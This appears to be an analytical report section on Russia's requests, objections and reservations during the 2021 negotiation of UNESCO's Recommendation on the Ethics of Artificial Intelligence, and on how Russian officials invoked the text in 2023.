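The table sorts Russia's recorded requests and concerns by outcome. The paragraph numbers refer to UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the states agreed to on 25 June.

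| What Russia wanted or objected to | Place in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "on a voluntary basis" | Clause asking states to apply the text | Accepted |
| Deleting the precedence of human rights (with Iran), and deleting "local customs and religious traditions" | 65 | Refused |
| Adding a reference to domestic legislation on open data (with Iran) | 75 | Refused, concern noted |
| Replacing "gender diversity" with "gender equality", or adding "boys and men" | 92 | Refused, concern noted |
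| Limiting ethical impact assessment, readiness assessment and evaluation | 49, 58, 131, 132 | Too late to amend, reservation noted |
| Whistle-blower protection, which has no counterpart in its law (with Iran) | 43 | Concern noted |
| Leaving out "minority languages" | 106 | Concern noted |
| Language about harmonising or developing AI norms | Preamble | Reservation noted |
| Difficulty in implementing parts of the text | Clause on business and other stakeholders | Reservation noted |

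None of these points concerns the subjectivity of AI. Geingos named no delegates except the meeting's officers, so her report doesn't show whether Fedorov helped prepare Russia's position.

### "On a voluntary basis"

In the September 2020 draft, the experts had simply recommended that states apply the provisions. Several delegations accepted Russia's addition, though they thought it unnecessary because everyone understood that the document was not binding. Other states shared Russia's concern. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), an assessment by the digital-rights group Global Partners Digital, reported that "many states" had stressed during the talks that the instrument was entirely voluntary.

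The words "voluntary basis" made no legal difference, though a government that ignores a provision can now quote them. They also made Russia's other requests harder to win, because the more Russia insisted that the text was voluntary, the weaker its case that any particular sentence demanded too much. The next clause asks states to involve businesses and other stakeholders, and most delegations didn't want to weaken it much, partly because they had just added "voluntary basis" to the previous clause. Russia could only record a reservation that it might have difficulty implementing parts of the Recommendation.

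Russia returned to the point at the General Conference in November. According to *第41回ユネスコ総会（結果報告）* (2022), a report by Japan's education ministry (MEXT), delegates amended the accompanying resolution at Russia's suggestion to make clear that UNESCO recommendations are not legally binding. Sixty-eight states spoke, nearly all in favour, and the conference adopted the Recommendation itself without changes. *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a set of slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, concludes that technical amendments from Russia, China and others left the resolution's substance unchanged. The two accounts are compatible because UNESCO recommendations were already non-binding.

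At that conference, Russia also objected to wording that seemed to oblige states to carry out the Paris Declaration, a set of education commitments. France, Lithuania and Belgium didn't want to weaken the declaration, but the delegates changed "urges" to "invites", according to MEXT. Russia's insistence on "voluntary" therefore looks more like its general policy at UNESCO than a view about AI.

Journalists also asked what would happen to a non-binding text. UNESCO officials replied that the member states realised the world "needs" the agreement, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). This reply explains why states adopted the text but gives no reason why they would follow it.

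### Human rights, customs and domestic law

Under paragraph 65 of the Recommendation, states should ensure that AI actors, meaning everyone involved in a system's life cycle from researchers to users, comply with international human rights law. States should also consider "local customs and religious traditions", but with due regard to "the precedence and universality of human rights".

If a video platform's algorithm hides posts by women whose clothing offends local custom, the women's rights take precedence under paragraph 65. Russia and Iran wanted to delete the word "precedence", which would have made it easier for a government to say that it had weighed rights against custom and preferred custom. Without the word, AI actors would still have had to comply with human rights law.

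Russia was also alone in wanting to delete the reference to customs and traditions. This is puzzling, since those words help any government that wants to limit rights in the name of tradition. Geingos recorded no reason. Perhaps Russia disliked the word "local", which could cover the customs of its own regions, or perhaps it offered to trade one phrase for the other. The other states thought the original struck a delicate balance between social diversity and human rights, and they kept both phrases.

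The request about precedence fits a warning GPD gave in April 2021, before the talks ended, that some people saw ethics as an opportunity to avoid obligations under human rights law. GPD didn't name Russia, and the warning could describe many other governments. By August, GPD found the final text "more clearly grounded" in human rights than earlier versions, so the negotiation as a whole went against Russia on this point.

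A smaller dispute concerned open data. Under paragraph 75 of the Recommendation, states should promote open data, for example through public repositories of state-funded data and source code. Russia and Iran wanted to add that progress on open data must be in line with national legislation. A large majority refused. They answered that a non-binding text would not override anyone's laws, and that they had already agreed not to weaken it with such amendments.

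Russia had some grounds for its request, because the states mentioned domestic legislation elsewhere in the Recommendation, as in paragraph 18 on the environment and paragraph 120 on exporting AI systems. But in paragraph 75 the addition would have let a government keep its data closed by law and still say it was following the Recommendation. Russia also had less need for the addition because the states had agreed in paragraph 46 that they can regulate data "generated within or passing through their territories".

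### Gender diversity

Paragraph 92 recommends incentives for girls and women to enter AI research as part of promoting "gender diversity". Russia reopened the paragraph in June because it was uncomfortable with the term, and asked Geingos to record that not all countries recognise gender diversity as a concept.

In a paragraph about recruiting women, the term most naturally means a better balance of men and women. It can also mean recognising more than two genders, which is probably what worried Russia. Russia preferred "gender equality", which was already in paragraphs 87 and 89 and would have kept the incentives for women intact. It also proposed adding "boys and men", which would have made the paragraph's purpose less clear. The other states wanted to keep the emphasis on women and girls, who face particular difficulties in AI, and pointed out that gender is one of UNESCO's two global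 priorities. These are good reasons for refusing to add boys and men, but they don't explain why "gender equality" would have been worse.

### Who evaluates a country's policy

Russia's broadest objection concerned UNESCO's role. The Recommendation provides for ethical impact assessment and for readiness assessment, which examines how well prepared a country's laws, institutions and infrastructure are to put the text into practice. Russia wanted UNESCO to offer both only "upon request". It also thought that the monitoring section put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it said was not UNESCO's job, and that such a long section was premature for so new a subject.

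Russia raised these points too late, because the chair allowed states to reopen only amendments they had already submitted. Russia therefore reserved its position. Many states answered that UNESCO regularly sets standards and develops methods. The head of UNESCO's social and human sciences sector added that the organisation would offer practical tools, as it had for earlier agreements.

In substance, Russia came closer to success than the outcome suggests. In September 2020 the experts had promised support to "Member States" and a "globally accepted methodology" for ethical impact assessment. By June 2021 the wording, in paragraph 49, was "interested Member States" and a "UNESCO methodology". A state that isn't interested can decline the support, so the new wording comes close to "upon request". The delegates added "interested" during the working consultations, but Geingos didn't say who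 proposed it.

Russia also wanted "Ethical Impact Assessment" in lower case in paragraph 49. In lower case, the phrase describes a type of procedure that each country could design for itself, rather than a particular UNESCO product with a capitalised name and an abbreviation. The capitals stayed in paragraph 49, although paragraph 50 uses lower case in "impact assessments, such as ethical impact assessment". GPD considered UNESCO's task of developing the method one of the most significant outcomes of the talks. Its concern, unlike Russia's, was that ethical assessments might distract governments and companies from assessments based purely on human rights.

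### Whistle-blowers, languages and norms

The words "whistle-blowers protection" in paragraph 43 were not in the September draft. Russia and Iran said that their laws do not distinguish whistle-blowers as a category, so the provision would be meaningless there. This objection is weak because the Recommendation asks governments to pass new laws where they need them. The states kept the words because some countries may treat whistle-blowers as a threat. An engineer who finds that a hiring system rejects older applicants, for instance, may be the only person able to report it.

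Russia wanted more protection for languages than most states did. Paragraph 106 calls for teaching materials on AI ethics in "local languages, including indigenous languages". Most states thought that "local" already covered minority languages, but Russia feared that the wording could exclude some speakers. Geingos didn't record which minorities Russia had in mind. Tatar is plainly a local language in Tatarstan, so the wording would matter more for people such as Russian speakers in Latvia, whose government might not regard Russian as local. Concern for such speakers may have been Russia's motive, but the objection is reasonable either way.

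Russia's reservation about norms comes closest to something Fedorov had said. In September the experts wrote that ethical standards and international law could help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms". Some states objected that nobody had an international mandate to harmonise these norms, and that variety might even be useful. The final preamble refers to "developing AI-related norms". Russia considered even this premature before international ethical standards had been adopted. Fedorov had also wanted ethical norms to come before rules and technical standards. He may have influenced the Russian position, but the idea of agreeing on principles before writing rules is too common to show that he did.

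### Legal personality and the list of protected groups

Two other results of the negotiation would have suited Russia, but there is no evidence that it brought them about. One is the ban on legal personality for AI systems, which was already in the experts' drafts. Geingos recorded a "strong consensus" for keeping the ban as a way to uphold human oversight, and didn't name any state as its main supporter. Russia probably supported keeping it too.

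The only recorded doubt came from Japan. Its delegates said it was important to keep legal personality open for discussion, because there was no international agreement on the question and it might matter in the future. They didn't propose giving AI systems rights, and Japan accepted the text.

The ban also lets a company be the responsible party without any individual having to answer for the damage. Final responsibility must lie with "natural or legal persons", a phrase that covers companies as well as people, although Inter Press Service explained it as meaning humans.

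The other change was to the list of grounds on which nobody should be treated as worth less or shut out of AI's benefits. The experts' September 2020 draft included "sexual orientation and gender identity" in paragraphs 13, 19 and 28. The adopted list omits that phrase, along with sex, property and indigenous origin, and adds race, colour and descent. It ends with "any other grounds", so a state can still read it as covering gay and transgender people, but can also leave them out more easily.

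The states could not agree on the list in April 2021 and set up a working group. The full meeting at first rejected the group's version, but the delegates returned to it during the working consultations and approved it. Geingos didn't say which states wanted which words. The phrase may have been removed before the meeting, when UNESCO's secretariat worked governments' written comments into the draft.

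Russia very likely preferred the shorter list, given its objection to "gender diversity". But dozens of UNESCO's members criminalise same-sex relations, and any of them could have asked for the change. The governments' written comments from 2020 and Geingos's preliminary report on the April session are the most likely places to find out who did.

### Russia's use of the Recommendation since 2021

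Since the Recommendation was adopted, Russian officials have presented it as something their country helped to create and already follows. They did so in October 2023 at a conference on implementing it, held at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university. Pankova (2023) describes the speeches in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*. She works at the MGIMO centre that co-organised the event, so her account is not independent.

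Tatyana Dovgalenko, executive secretary of Russia's commission for UNESCO, told the conference that the Recommendation was voluntary, but that Russia had begun to implement it through its national AI ethics code before it was adopted. S. A. Zakharova, an official from the president's office, called the code an important contribution to the Recommendation. Dovgalenko's claim that the code implemented the Recommendation is easier to believe than Zakharova's that the code contributed to it. The first organisations signed the code in October 2021, four months after the states had agreed the UNESCO text, so its drafters could have consulted that text. The finished code came too late to influence the text, although earlier drafts might have done. The code also had a domestic origin, since according to Zakharova it followed an instruction that President Putin gave in 2020.

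According to Zakharova, the code had more than 250 signatories by late 2023, including 19 foreign organisations from 16 countries. A commission oversees its implementation, and she said every signatory had an "ethics commissioner". This resembles the "independent AI Ethics Officer" suggested in paragraph 58 of the Recommendation, one of the paragraphs on which Russia had reserved its position. It is unclear how independent the Russian commissioners are of their employers. Zakharova expected certification of AI systems to come next, partly voluntary and partly mandatory. Russia therefore doesn't seem to oppose assessment itself, and its objections in 2021 were largely about who should be in charge of it.

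Even that disagreement seems to have eased. UNESCO published its methods for readiness assessment and ethical impact assessment in August 2023. Two months later, according to Pankova, Dovgalenko drew the conference's attention to both as aids to practical progress. This required little of Russia, since it remained free not to use them.

Foreign minister Lavrov sent a greeting that called for a "common regulatory environment" for new technologies. In 2021 Russia had said it was premature to discuss developing norms and wanted to wait for ethical standards, which existed by 2023. Lavrov also wanted AI introduced without undermining "the foundations of society and the state". This phrase illustrates a problem that GPD had seen in the Recommendation, where undefined terms such as "ethical values" let governments choose interpretations that conflict with human rights. A government could use Lavrov's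 phrase to justify monitoring its critics, even though paragraph 26 of the Recommendation rules out using AI for mass surveillance.

Fedorov still had a public role in 2023. MGIMO's programme *National experience in implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation* (2023) lists him as moderator of the opening session, on AI ethics and global governance. Others had taken over the practical work on the code. Andrey Neznamov, who chaired the code's commission, was scheduled to speak in the next session, alongside participants from Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus. The four organisers included the Foreign Ministry and Russia's commission for UNESCO, but not the AI committee that Fedorov had served as executive secretary.

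Dovgalenko also said that a first report on implementing the Recommendation was due in 2025, which matches UNESCO's usual four-year cycle. It is unclear whether Russia has submitted its own report. Such a report would be more informative than the speeches if it covered the provisions Russia had said it would struggle with, including whistle-blower protection.
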